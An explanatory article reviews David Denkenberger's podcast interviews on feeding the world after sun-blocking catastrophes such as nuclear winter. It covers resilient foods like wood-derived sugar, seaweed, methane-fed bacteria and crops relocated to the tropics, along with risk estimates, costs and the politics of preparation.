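# David Denkenberger's podcast interviews on feeding everyone in global catastrophes

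## The interviews and the disasters they discuss

David Denkenberger is a mechanical engineer who studies how people could eat after a catastrophe that ruins harvests worldwide. In 2017 he co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches and plans for resilient foods, whose production people can scale up quickly when normal farming fails. In his earlier interviews he called them "alternate" or "alternative" foods. In four long podcast interviews between 2018 and 2021, he argued that humanity could feed itself even if smoke or dust blocked much of the sunlight for years, and that preparing for this would be cheap, but hardly anyone was doing it.

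### From mushrooms to a nonprofit

Denkenberger earned engineering degrees from Penn State, Princeton and the University of Colorado Boulder, where he wrote his doctoral thesis on a heat exchanger that he patented. He taught at the University of Alaska Fairbanks during the years of the interviews. He had become an associate professor at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand by 2026, when it published *Could leaves help feed humanity after disaster?* He counts 156 publications that he has written or co-written, and he gives half his income to ALLFED.

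In Clearer Thinking's *What does humanity need to survive after a global catastrophe?* (2021), Denkenberger said his work began with a long list of catastrophes. He assessed how bad each might be and how much work people had already done on it. Most of that work was on prevention. He found little on what to do if prevention failed, and thought an engineer might be able to help with that.

The idea came to Denkenberger in 2011, when he read a paper titled *Fungi and Sustainability*. The paper noted that mushrooms flourished on dead trees after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that fungi might rule the world again once humans went extinct. Denkenberger wondered why people should not eat the mushrooms and stay alive. He then looked for other ways to turn dead plants, or even fossil fuels, into food. In 2014 he and Joshua Pearce, a materials engineer he had known since they were undergraduates,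 published the results as a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. Pearce recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (2019) that his friend wanted to treat the question as an engineering problem rather than a social one. Much of the hosts' later questioning was about the social side.

### The four interviews

Two of the interviews come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that tackle large global problems. Robert Wiblin hosts its podcast, and Keiran Harris produces it. *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), their first conversation with Denkenberger, was released on 27 December as episode 50. It covers the causes of a food collapse, the candidate foods and the cost-effectiveness estimates, and it contains the only sustained argument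 about how likely a nuclear war is.

An interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, followed on 30 September 2019. The host, Ariel Conn, spoke to Denkenberger and Pearce together and kept asking practical questions, such as whether the same techniques could help hungry people now or an island after a hurricane, and how households might keep their power on.

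Two more interviews appeared in November 2021. Spencer Greenberg's, episode 81 of Clearer Thinking, came out on the 25th. It is the most compact overview, and it spends nearly as much time on failures of the electricity supply as on failures of the harvest. Four days later, Wiblin and Harris (2021) published episode 117, *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone*, which goes further into production methods and costs. Sahil Shah, who runs a British seaweed business, joined for part of it.

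80,000 Hours reissued episode 50 in April 2021 as *Dr David Denkenberger on how to feed all 8 billion people*, part of a ten-part introduction to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some listeners objected that food for disasters was hardly central to the movement. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Launching a new resource*, Wiblin and Harris agreed. They had picked the episode to show "entrepreneurship, independent thinking, and general creativity", so its inclusion doesn't show that they ranked the problem among the most pressing.

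### Three kinds of disaster

Denkenberger started with three catastrophes that could cut sunlight for years: a nuclear winter, a supervolcanic eruption and a large asteroid impact. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and cools and dims the planet. He uses this as the case to plan for because it would last longest. Black soot absorbs sunlight, warms up and rises further, so it can stay aloft for a decade, whereas the paler particles from a volcano might block the sun for only a couple of years. In Wiblin and Harris's 2021 episode, he described a severe nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, a fall of 8°C within a year, and about 40% of the usual light. Rainfall over land might drop by half. Most present crops would fail where they now grow, but some light would remain, and several of his proposed foods depend on it.

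His second concern is a sudden loss of roughly 3% to 30% of world food production, which he calls a 10% shortfall. A war between India and Pakistan with about 100 nuclear weapons could cause one. An eruption like the one in 1815, which brought a "year without a summer" and famine in parts of Europe, or a disease that attacked the grass family could also do so. Wheat, maize, rice and sugar cane are all grasses, and together they supply about two-thirds of human calories once animal feed is included.

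Bad weather on several continents at once may be the most likely cause of a global food shortage. Denkenberger cited a UK government study that put the chance at about 1% a year now and about 80% over the century. A constant 1% a year from 2018 to 2100 would give a total of 56%. The study's figure is higher because climate change is expected to make extreme weather more common.

Denkenberger argues that a 10% loss of food could be a catastrophe because of its effect on prices, even though people waste more than that and feed more than that to animals. People in rich countries would go on buying meat, grain would become far more expensive, and hundreds of millions of poor people could no longer afford enough to eat. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 episode, he also said that a shortage could frighten governments and raise tensions to the point of full-scale nuclear war, turning the milder disaster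 into the worst one.

Later interviews gave more attention to the loss of electricity and industry. A solar storm could burn out the large transformers on which power grids depend. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude could do the same, and would also wreck electronics; an early test knocked out power in Hawaii, far from the explosion. Denkenberger also discussed a coordinated cyber attack and a pandemic so severe that power-station staff stayed at home. The sun would still shine in all these cases, but farms would lose fertiliser, pesticides, tractors and irrigation pumps, and he estimated that production would fall by about half. Water and heating would become urgent before food did. Replacing one large transformer can take six months or a year in ordinary times, and he told Clearer Thinking that he was unsure how anyone would make the parts if the failure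 were global. Still, he judged these disasters somewhat less bad or less likely than the sun-blocking ones, and ALLFED had put less work into them.

### Why stored food is not enough

The obvious way to prepare for a few years without harvests is to store more food. Denkenberger estimated that current stocks would last from two or three months, just before the northern harvest, to about six months, just after it. People often say that world grain stocks would last two months, which he called about right, but for the wrong reasons. That figure divides the stocks by current grain use, and animals eat about half of that grain, so people could make it last longer. But half of human calories come from foods other than grain, and the world stores much less of those, so the two errors roughly cancel. He believed that Switzerland, and perhaps China, held about a year's supply. In a disaster lasting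 five or ten years, everyone would starve if the world's stock were shared equally.

To show how large a sufficient stockpile would be, he asked Wiblin and Harris's listeners to picture a 160-litre oil drum, which holds enough dry food for one person for one year. Feeding seven billion people for five years would take 35 billion drums, which if stacked would reach to the moon and back 40 times. The arithmetic is correct for drums a little under 90 centimetres tall.

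He put the cost of stockpiling food at "many trillions" of dollars in 2018 and at tens of trillions in 2021. In the Clearer Thinking transcript, the higher figure is for a billion people, which is probably a slip because it would imply thousands of dollars per person per year. It fits the whole population better, since 35 billion person-years of food at a dollar a day come to about $13 trillion. He also objects that a stockpile built slowly would not protect against a disaster in the next few years, while building one quickly would raise food prices and kill some of the people who are already malnourished.

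### How likely is a nuclear winter?

The case for preparing depends on how likely these disasters are, and most of that likelihood comes from nuclear war. Denkenberger estimated that an asteroid large enough to block the sun hits once every 10 million to 100 million years, and that a comparable eruption occurs once every 100,000 to a million years. His estimate for nuclear winter depended on the chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia and the chance that such a war would cause agriculture to collapse.

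He put the second at about 20%. He used "global agricultural collapse" to mean that today's crops could no longer grow where they are now. His figure lies between the views of people who expect nuclear winter after any full-scale war and people who expect none. It is fairly low because he allowed for wars in which each side targeted the other's industry or missiles and spared city centres, so less would burn. The rest of the uncertainty is about how much of a city burns, how much of that becomes smoke, how high the smoke rises, how much light it blocks and how crops respond.

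The first number, for which Denkenberger's model used a mean risk of 1.9% a year, was harder to estimate. He took it from Seth Baum and Tony Barrett of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had studied past false alarms and close calls and worked out what else would have had to go wrong for each to end in war. Denkenberger remembered their range as about 0.1% to 10% a year, which Wiblin thought was close to having no clue.

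Wiblin then tested the mean, 1.8% a year, against history. If that risk were constant, the chance of at least one all-out war in 70 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.018)^70, or 72%, but there had been no such war. Denkenberger had offered 1945 as a check, since one nuclear war in 73 years is 1.4% a year. Wiblin rejected the comparison because only one side had the bomb in 1945.

Denkenberger replied that the mean should not be used in that formula. Using the whole distribution, he calculated a 38% chance of war in the rest of the century. He is right about the method, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the annual risk has an 18% chance of being 10% and an 82% chance of being 0.1%, for a mean of about 1.9%. Over 82 years, war is almost certain at the higher risk and has about an 8% chance at the lower one. The weighted average is roughly 25%, whereas a constant annual risk of 1.9% would give 79%.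 High values raise the annual average, but however high they are, the chance of war over a century cannot exceed 100%.

If the annual risk p were constant, the same 38% chance of war over 82 years would mean 1 − (1 − p)^82 = 0.38, so p would be about 0.0058, or 0.6% a year. Wiblin guessed 0.5% or 0.6% on the spot, and Denkenberger agreed. At that rate, the chance of war over 70 years is about one in three, so seven decades without one is not very surprising.

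Wiblin's objection still applies in another form, though. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of going 70 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in a thousand. The decades without one are therefore strong evidence against the high values, which account for most of the 1.9%. Denkenberger accepted that the estimate should be somewhat lower, but the 38% doesn't seem to include that correction. He countered that the Baum and Barrett model covers only wars that start by mistake, not deliberate attacks, and that humanity may have been lucky, but neither point settles how large the correction should be. His figures of 38% and 20% multiply to about an 8% chance that nuclear war causes agricultural collapse this century. With a constant war risk of 0.1% a year, the chance would be under 2%.

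Denkenberger's 20% remains one researcher's estimate, which later evidence can neither confirm nor rule out. The most authoritative recent assessment is the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) quotes its terms of reference, the "non-fallout atmospheric effects of plausible scenarios for nuclear war". These concern the consequences of nuclear war, so the report does not support 1.9% or 38%. The National Academies found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage from explosion to social effects. The largest uncertainties were in fire and smoke, and in how people would respond. This supports Denkenberger's account of why experts disagree. The National Academies recommended that US agencies support systematic comparisons between models.

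The evidence is firmer on what would happen if large amounts of soot did reach the upper atmosphere. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reported that, in line with modelling since the 1980s, the larger soot scenarios would severely disrupt farming and, in some cases, cause cooling greater than that of the last ice age. Fish stocks would suffer too, limiting how far the sea could make up for lost harvests. The United Nations' first scientific panel on the subject will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* item reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026).

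## How people could be fed without normal harvests

A person needs about half a kilogram of dry food a day, so feeding eight billion people for five years would take a little over seven billion tonnes. Forests hold hundreds of billions of tonnes of wood and leaves, as Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris in 2018, and natural gas and other fossil fuels hold even more energy. People can't digest any of these, so most of his proposals are ways of turning them into food. The rest are ways of growing food in whatever light remains. Production has to start before stored food runs out a few months into the disaster.

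Much of this depends on working factories. Denkenberger assumed that a war between the United States and Russia might destroy about 20% of the world's industry, and that the rest could switch to making food, as American car makers switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. That assumption is open to doubt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any explosion. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) models a severe nuclear winter in which industry fails. In that model, farmers using draught animals could feed over half the world's population by the fourth year, but stored food would run out long before then.

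Denkenberger argues that growing crops indoors under electric lamps, a common suggestion, would feed few people because photosynthesis wastes nearly all the energy. Typical crops store about 0.3% of the light that reaches them, and algae in ideal conditions perhaps 3%. He calculated that using all the world's electricity to grow the most efficient algae would feed about 5% of people. A rough check gives a similar figure. The world generates about four times as much electrical energy as its people need in food, so if lamps turn half of it into light and algae store 3% of that light, the yield is 4 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 6% of what people need. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) examined how the United States could eat if every crop died, and found that growing crops indoors would take almost seven times the country's electricity, even before heat losses.

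### Sugar from wood

Wood is mostly cellulose and hemicellulose, which are long chains of sugar molecules, bound up with an indigestible material called lignin. To make sugar, a factory grinds the wood, removes the lignin and adds fungal or bacterial enzymes that cut the chains. Some biofuel factories already do this with maize stalks and then ferment the sugar into ethanol, whereas Denkenberger would keep the sugar as food.

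The world has few such plants, but it has many paper mills, which already grind wood. He said on Clearer Thinking that a mill has about 80% of the equipment required. In Wiblin and Harris's 2021 episode, he estimated that getting all of a person's calories from sugar made in converted mills would cost about a dollar a day, even if construction crews worked round the clock and the factories ran for only ten years. The world spends roughly $500 billion a year on building similar factories. If it spent that money on converting paper mills instead, the mills could supply about 30% of human calories by the end of the first year. In his 2014 book, he had expected sugar to supply 100% in that time.

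The 30% figure assumes that every paper mill converts, which Denkenberger did not expect. Richards made a similar calculation for American paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants. If all of them converted, they could supply 52% of the country's calories over a year, using about 40% of the wood it already harvests. Richards doubted that all of them could convert and counted on half as much, about three months' food. Halving Denkenberger's world figure in the same way would bring it down to about 15%.

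In 2018, Denkenberger said that the sugar might contain toxins and that he wanted to find out whether factories could remove them. A year later he told the Future of Life Institute about Comet Bio, a company turning leaves and stalks into edible sugar, so purification is at least possible for crop waste. But the sugar contains no protein, and nobody could live on it alone.

### Protein from gas

Some bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. A factory bubbles the gas through a tank of liquid, adds nitrogen and other nutrients, and harvests the bacteria, which are 50% to 80% protein. Companies already sell them as animal feed. Denkenberger estimated that supplying all of a person's calories this way would cost about $2 a day.

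The bacteria multiply quickly, but the tanks are specialised and he found no existing factories that could easily be converted. With the same construction budget, new plants could meet about 20% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, but only about 2% of its calorie needs. They would also compete with the paper mills for money, engineers and steel. His 2021 model of the whole food supply therefore included the sugar and left out the methane protein.

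Richards is more hopeful about methane, at least for the United States. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16% of its annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. People would also need other foods or supplements. Builders could probably finish the factories before food ran out, though with little room for error. The United States could live on its stores for at least 21 months, even if disaster struck just before the autumn harvest, provided people ate the grain now fed to animals. Denkenberger estimates that the world's stores would last two to six months, so the American result doesn't apply to most countries.

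Other microbes live on hydrogen, which a factory can make by splitting water with electricity. Growing food this way avoids the energy losses of photosynthesis. In 2021, about a dozen companies were trying to sell the product as human food. Denkenberger had studied it with small grants from NASA, since astronauts might eat it too.

### Seaweed on ropes

Denkenberger had not yet had time to study seaweed in 2018, but it later became one of his leading candidates. It often grows ten metres down, so it tolerates dim light, and the sea cools more slowly than the land. Farmers tie small pieces to long ropes, hang the ropes from buoys near the surface, and cut off the new growth as it appears.

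Several seaweed species could still grow 10% a day in a nuclear winter. At that rate the crop doubles every 7.3 days, and one tonne becomes 17 tonnes in a month and about 300 in two months. The difficulty is making enough rope to hold it. Denkenberger calculated that the world would have to increase its rope-twisting capacity 300-fold. He thought this less absurd than it sounds, because a twisting machine costs about $10,000 and people have made rope in their garages with a drill. Manufacturers already make the synthetic fibre, mostly for clothing. Empty bottles could serve as buoys, and rowing boats could tend the farms nearest the shore.

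On these assumptions, seaweed could supply 160% of human calories in less than a year from under 1% of the ocean's area. *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (2024), an ALLFED modelling study, estimated that the scale-up would take around 9 to 14 months, so his timing was at the optimistic end. It also found that the main limit was how fast farms could be built. In the model, seaweed grew faster after a worse war, because a cooling sea mixes more nutrients up from below.

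People could not eat anything like 160%, however, because seaweed contains so much iodine. Boiling might remove some of it. Denkenberger also pointed to a group of Peace Corps workers who took water-purifying tablets for more than a year, thinking they were vitamins. They swallowed 50 times the recommended upper limit of iodine every day and had only minor, reversible problems. He concluded that people might safely get about a quarter of their calories from seaweed. One accident among people fit enough for the Peace Corps is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially for infants, pregnant women and people with thyroid disease, who would be eating the same food.

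Shah, the British seaweed farmer, said that China and Indonesia grow seaweed on a large scale, but in Britain it is a luxury, and getting permission for one farm can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. Governments would have to suspend such rules immediately for farmers to get their ropes into the water on time.

### Cool-weather crops in the tropics

In the severe nuclear winter that Denkenberger plans for, sunlight would be dim, but much of the tropics would stay above freezing. He proposed growing potatoes, wheat, barley, sugar beet and canola there. After moving to Alaska, he noticed that the Aleutian Islands have a climate much like the one he expected near the equator. They are cloudy, fairly dry and too cold in summer for trees, but potatoes grow there. Tropical farmers would need seed from colder countries and training in unfamiliar crops. They could use the fertiliser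 and tractors that farms further north no longer needed.

In 2018 Denkenberger talked about getting perhaps a quarter of the world's food from relocated crops. By 2021 his preliminary estimate was about half of what people need, because he had become less worried about soil, frost and ultraviolet light. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) broadly supports this. In its model of six major crops, which Denkenberger also worked on, calories fall by 85% in the worst year if farmers change nothing. Planting different crops in different places could double what is left, to about 30% of present output. Because the world now grows two or three times as much food as people need, that 30% could cover 60% to 90% of needs if none of it went to animals, fuel or waste. Blouin and colleagues still expect widespread famine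 in the severe scenarios if relocation is the only response.

No one had tested models like this one in such dim light. Denkenberger said in 2018 that he was setting up an experiment, and the first results from growth chambers appeared in May 2026. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes in the light and temperatures expected after an extreme nuclear war. Under tropical conditions, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. Canola and potatoes did roughly as well as they normally do, though the team had only one pot of each.

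Under temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still pick the grain by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Crop models don't include this problem, so they may overstate how much grain temperate countries could grow. The wheat results come from six pots in the tropical chamber, but they are the first physical evidence for a central part of Denkenberger's plan. They support moving crops to the tropics.

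Soot absorbs heat, which speeds up ozone loss and lets more ultraviolet light through. In 2021 Denkenberger thought that this would matter after a regional war, but that smoke would block the rays in an extreme nuclear winter. Later work partly contradicts him. Shi and colleagues (2025) modelled the effect on maize in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*. In the worst case annual production fell by 80% and ultraviolet damage could take another 7%, according to ScienceBlog, and yields needed 7 to 12 years to recover. The ultraviolet loss seems to arise only in the most severe wars, the reverse of what he expected, although it is small compared with the damage from cold and darkness.

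Greenhouses could bring back some warm-weather crops. Denkenberger describes an unheated wooden frame with a thin plastic sheet nailed over it, which would keep the air inside 5 to 10°C warmer than outside. In the tropics, that might be enough for maize, rice and soybeans. He once thought the world could not make enough sheeting, but then found that the machines that produce it are fairly cheap. By the end of the first year, greenhouses might provide a fifth of human calories. They would add about $1 a day to the cost of a person's food, bringing a rice-based diet to around $2 a day.

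### Foods that moved down the list

Denkenberger started with mushrooms, but they are an expensive and wasteful source of calories. They are about 90% water, so a person living on them would have to eat five kilograms a day. Growing enough for everyone would fill a third of the world's building space. Growing them outdoors on logs was the only method in his book that would run out of raw material, and Richards estimates that growing mushrooms takes 15 to 25 times as much wood as making sugar with the same calories. But one mushroom can release a billion spores and some kinds mature within weeks, so mushrooms could help feed people until the factories are ready.

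Leaves could also help early on. People grind them, squeeze out the juice and boil it until a protein concentrate rises to the surface. A French factory has done this industrially. The method recovers only about 10% of the calories in the leaves, and as of 2019 nobody had checked whether concentrate from common trees such as oak and maple was safe. In *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar*, Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2026) calculated that factories using clover and alfalfa instead could meet the world's protein needs within two years, at a retail price of $1 to $2 a day for a person's full energy needs. Farmers would first have to grow several times as much of both plants as they do now. In the first year, factories making both leaf protein and sugar would supply only about 5% of the world's calories.

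Denkenberger's clearest downward revision was to his estimate for fish. Half the world's catch comes from the 0.1% of the ocean where deep water brings nutrients to the surface. In 2018 he expected a cooling ocean to create more such places and thought the catch could rise greatly for a time. He suggested putting unused farm fertiliser into the sea to prolong the increase. By 2021 he had found that the ocean would mix less than he had thought. The nutrients that did reach the surface would produce more food if used to grow seaweed, because fish lose much of the energy in what they eat.

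### Would people get the right nutrients?

Denkenberger told Wiblin in 2018 that people would need a mixture of roughly all ten foods in his book to meet American dietary recommendations. They could survive on fewer, and factories might grow bacteria rich in a missing vitamin. Canola became important in the later plans because sugar and potatoes contain almost no fat. Global catastrophe researcher Florian Jehn reviewed the evidence for a United Nations panel in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (2026). He cites a 2022 study that found resilient foods could prevent protein and vitamin deficiencies, and a 2025 study that found people in low-income countries could still be malnourished without trade and a great deal of aid. Denkenberger had said in 2021 that more work was needed on poor people's diets.

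### Wiblin's doubts about the modelling

Denkenberger's 2021 figures add up to 125% of human calories if sugar supplies 30%, seaweed 25%, outdoor crops 50% and greenhouses 20%. If each fell short by a fifth, the total would be just enough, leaving nothing for animals or waste. He had been more confident in 2018, when he thought it technically possible to feed everyone two or three times over. Wiblin said then that many of the estimates might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Denkenberger agreed they were rough but said research had to start somewhere, and that even rough numbers could show that mushrooms would multiply faster than cows.

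Wiblin raised the point again in 2021. He doubted that economists' models, which are built to predict how a policy might change the world as it is, would work for a world reorganised around producing rope and wood sugar, and he asked how much faith anyone should have in the results. Denkenberger called this "definitely a concern". His team's model was still simple. It tracked stored food, the slaughter of livestock and the cheapest resilient foods, which all drew on a single construction budget, and its results suggested that production could exceed what people need.

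The costs he quotes are also based on roughly today's prices for gas, wood and labour. In a disaster, food factories would bid up the price of gas just as people needed more of it to heat colder homes. Denkenberger expected a worldwide recession to push the price down, but he had not calculated the net effect. Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, later described a fuller model that would cover nutrition and whether the poorest people could afford to eat.

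Wiblin then asked whether there would be enough skilled workers, and whether industries had ever switched production as fast as their planners expected. Denkenberger said that ALLFED wanted to run pilots to find out, but he did not offer a historical comparison.

Even so, the conversation changed Wiblin's mind about feasibility. In 2018 he had said he loved the idea "whether it's practical or not". In his introduction to the 2021 episode, he said feeding the world through disasters "might be far easier than people think". According to the episode's notes, however, many of the ideas could prove impractical in real conditions.

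### From models to pilots

By 2026, companies and farmers were producing several of these foods on a large scale for other purposes. There is much less evidence that people could produce them quickly, in bad conditions and for billions of people.

| Food | Large-scale production in normal times | Tests for disaster use | Known only from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar from wood | A few biofuel plants make it on the way to ethanol | ALLFED proposed converting a small university paper plant | Converting the world's mills within a year |
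| Methane protein | Companies make animal feed | None by ALLFED | Fast construction worldwide |
| Seaweed | Farms in China and Indonesia | ALLFED proposed a rope-twisting machine | Growth in a nuclear winter; the 300-fold increase in rope |
| Cool-weather crops | Ordinary farming in cool climates | Growth chambers in 2026 | Yields in tropical fields |
| Simple greenhouses | Ordinary plastic greenhouses | ALLFED proposed a prototype | Covering enough land within a year |

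ALLFED has wanted to move beyond models for years. In its 2021 review, it said it was ready to help set up pilots, such as converting a paper factory. In its 2023 funding appeal, it estimated the costs of four pilots: $160,000 for a greenhouse prototype, $170,000 for a rope-twisting machine, $250,000 for a machine to make plastic sheet, and about $2.2 million to convert a university's small paper plant. That year, however, it moved some resources towards policy work. On its current resilient foods page, ALLFED mentions only that it has "assessed options for pilot projects", and in February 2026 Jehn still listed piloting among the field's needs.

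Jehn concluded that people could physically grow and make enough food during a nuclear winter with the technology they already have, and he thinks trade and coordination are the harder problems. But ALLFED researchers wrote much of the work behind that conclusion, including the field's main survey, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). ALLFED staff also helped Jehn with his review. An outside team that converted even one mill would add a kind of evidence the field lacks. It would also test the schedule. ALLFED's appeal allowed about 48 months for three people to convert the small university plant, while the 30% estimate for sugar assumes the world could convert its paper mills in 12 months.

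## Whether preparing in advance would save lives

Knowing how to make food without normal harvests would save lives only if people started in time and the poor could afford the food. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 episode, Denkenberger estimated that about 10% of people would survive a sun-blocking catastrophe on stored food alone. Perhaps 30% would survive if governments knew about resilient foods, or heard of them before resorting to further military action. Research and detailed plans could raise that to between 60% and 80%. Of the 7.6 billion people alive at the time, knowledge alone would save about 1.5 billion, and research and planning would save another 2.3 to 3.8 billion.

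These figures depend on who could afford to eat. Denkenberger assumed that countries would keep trading goods and sharing information but would not let in migrants, that food would have a single world price, and that nobody would give food away. Under these assumptions, the richest tenth of people would outbid everyone else for the stored food. He told the Future of Life Institute that they would spend about $90 trillion on it, or roughly $65 a day for each survivor over five years. If resilient foods sold at his target price of a dollar a day, 97% of people could afford them on their present incomes, and total spending would still be lower. Preparation would therefore benefit even people rich enough to survive without it, because they would pay less for food.

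Survival could fall below 10%. Wiblin passed on a listener's point that the Southern Hemisphere might cool much less, so farming could continue in Australia, New Zealand and Chile, and tens or hundreds of millions of people would live even without preparation. Denkenberger replied that the smoke would spread worldwide and that hungry people elsewhere would still have large ships. If they reached the last places with food and nobody kept them out, everyone could starve.

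### What $100 million would buy

Denkenberger estimated that preparing would cost about $100 million, with a range of $30 million to $200 million. For the research, he estimated how many years of graduate-student work the candidate foods needed, and he knew as a professor what a student costs. People who grow protein from natural gas told him they had spent about $10 million on commercialising it, and he allowed for developing a few more foods in the same way. Planning would begin with reports and briefings for a few key people in each country, and someone would then have to keep the plans current and brief new officials. In 2019 he also included a backup radio network, which a shortwave expert at ALLFED expected to cost about $5 million. In his 2021 Clearer Thinking interview, he spoke of "hundreds of millions of dollars" for research, pilots and plans.

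Some of the work would go into spreading the news, since a disaster could happen before the research was finished. Denkenberger wanted a panel of experts with media training, journalists who knew to call them, and a message ready for social media. He also wanted to reach well-placed people in advance, such as Tim Benton, the UK government's former food security champion, who might be able to get word to the prime minister.

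The budget leaves out some of the measures that would do most to ensure success. Regular drills, like those armies hold, and converting factories ahead of time would each cost billions. Denkenberger would buy the cheapest improvements first, so industry would first try to switch over on a large scale during the disaster itself. The economist Robin Hanson, who later joined ALLFED's board, suggested a way to test readiness sooner. A government would tell firms to prepare, give the signal to start at a random time, and pay them according to how much food they were producing two months later. Denkenberger thought this was a great idea, but expensive for anything as large as a chemical plant.

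### Couldn't people work it out at the time?

Wiblin asked what a few dozen researchers could add by starting early, given that hundreds of millions of people would be thinking about food once the sky went dark. Denkenberger partly agreed. He said people might find ALLFED's work on the internet or invent the same methods themselves, and they would have better technology and education than the people of Leningrad, many of whom starved when the German army cut the city off in the Second World War.

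His main reply was that some steps take a fixed amount of time no matter how many people help. A test crop needs about three months to grow. Engineers have to run a pilot factory before they build large ones, and if the pilot fails they have to start again. When Ariel Conn asked how much time people would lose by improvising, he had no calculation but expected "many months". Pearce told her that most of the new foods would take about a year to reach full scale, so stored food would run out first, and any delay would lengthen the gap.

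Denkenberger also feared that governments would act on bad ideas. In a panic, a charismatic advocate might persuade one to use its electricity to grow crops under lamps. Leaders who believed that most people would inevitably die might decide to seize a neighbouring country's food before anyone told them of an alternative. He called this the "lifeboat ethic", in which each country wants its own people to be the survivors if only some can live.

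The argument about time is stronger than the argument about war. When Wiblin asked how confident he was that spreading the message would prevent a breakdown of law and security, Denkenberger answered, "Not very confident". His research is now public, so a government that searched for it in the first week might start closer to his 30% than his 10%. More publicity would then add less than his figures imply, and most of the benefit of new spending would have to come from experiments and pilots.

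### Would anyone believe the plan?

A government might promise food for everyone just to keep people calm, and Wiblin asked why anyone would believe such a promise. Denkenberger said the same doubt had come up at a workshop he ran in San Francisco in 2016. Participants thought any government would claim to have a plan, and many people would not believe it unless the government could point to work it had already done. He took this as a reason to make plans and demonstrate the foods beforehand.

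People might also believe the plan and still fail to carry it out. At a workshop in London in 2018, Denkenberger asked small groups to imagine an electromagnetic pulse had destroyed the grid in the eastern United States. He then asked them to suppose someone had spent $30 million beforehand on plans, radios and tested instructions for growing food by hand. One group doubted that people would be able or willing to follow the instructions, especially in cities, and thought the instructions would work much better if local government still functioned. Another group calculated that the money came to about ten pence per American and proposed training farmers, who could then teach others. These were short discussions among conference-goers about losing electricity, not sunlight, but they are relevant to any plan that relies on households doing something unfamiliar.

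ALLFED's media strategy makes the problem harder. By late 2018 it had become wary of mass publicity, after other effective altruists warned of possible downsides, and preferred to build relationships with journalists who would call when disaster struck. Most people would then first hear of resilient foods from officials and experts during a crisis, when they would have most reason to be suspicious. Denkenberger's answer depends on people having had the chance to see demonstrations beforehand, but in 2021 he told Clearer Thinking that showing the foods could be made, and quickly, was still "the next step".

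### If countries stop trading

All of Denkenberger's survival estimates assume that trade continues, but it might not. In Wiblin and Harris's 2021 episode, he pointed out that world food production fell short by less than 1% in 2007 and 2008, yet the price of rice rose three- or fourfold because countries banned exports. In a nuclear winter, the shortfall would be many times larger. Governments might also stop selling the fuel, minerals and machine parts that the food factories would need.

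Even a mutually profitable bargain would require trust. Britain has plenty of seed potatoes but could not grow them in a severe nuclear winter. It would benefit from sending them to a warmer country in return for a share of the harvest, but it would have to trust that country to deliver. Denkenberger suggested that governments negotiate such agreements now, so that they would already be committed if a catastrophe struck.

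Denkenberger thought self-interest could keep countries trading. Industrial countries at high latitudes would have factory-made food and seed to offer, countries nearer the equator would have crops and seaweed, and neither group could easily produce a complete diet alone. Greenberg was less sure how people would behave. He had seen shoppers scream at each other over batteries before a hurricane, but also volunteers directing traffic in New York when the lights failed. Denkenberger said that studies of local disasters often find people surprisingly cooperative, though people in those disasters know that help will come.

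ALLFED's response was to study countries one by one, mapping each country's wood, factories, land and coast, estimating how much food it could produce alone, and calculating how much worse off it would be without trade. Each government could then have a draft plan. Denkenberger expected officials to object that the draft was wrong and ignored classified information, but correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing. He also argued that countries export more readily when they feel sure of their own supply.

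That last argument could work against him, because a government might learn from a study that it could feed its own people only by keeping everything it produced. That would give it a better-informed reason to close its borders. The draft plans would help most where they revealed a surplus, or a need that only trade could meet. To prepare for a wider breakdown, Denkenberger wanted to develop foods that people could grow in their basements, although one of his candidates, methane-eating bacteria, would still need gas from the mains.

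### Would a backup plan make war more likely?

Fear of nuclear winter may help prevent nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev both cited 1980s research on it as a reason to cut their arsenals. Wiblin asked whether a plan to feed the survivors would make leaders more complacent. When Conn raised the same worry, Denkenberger compared it to opposing the jaws of life, the tool rescuers use to cut people out of crashed cars, because it might encourage reckless driving.

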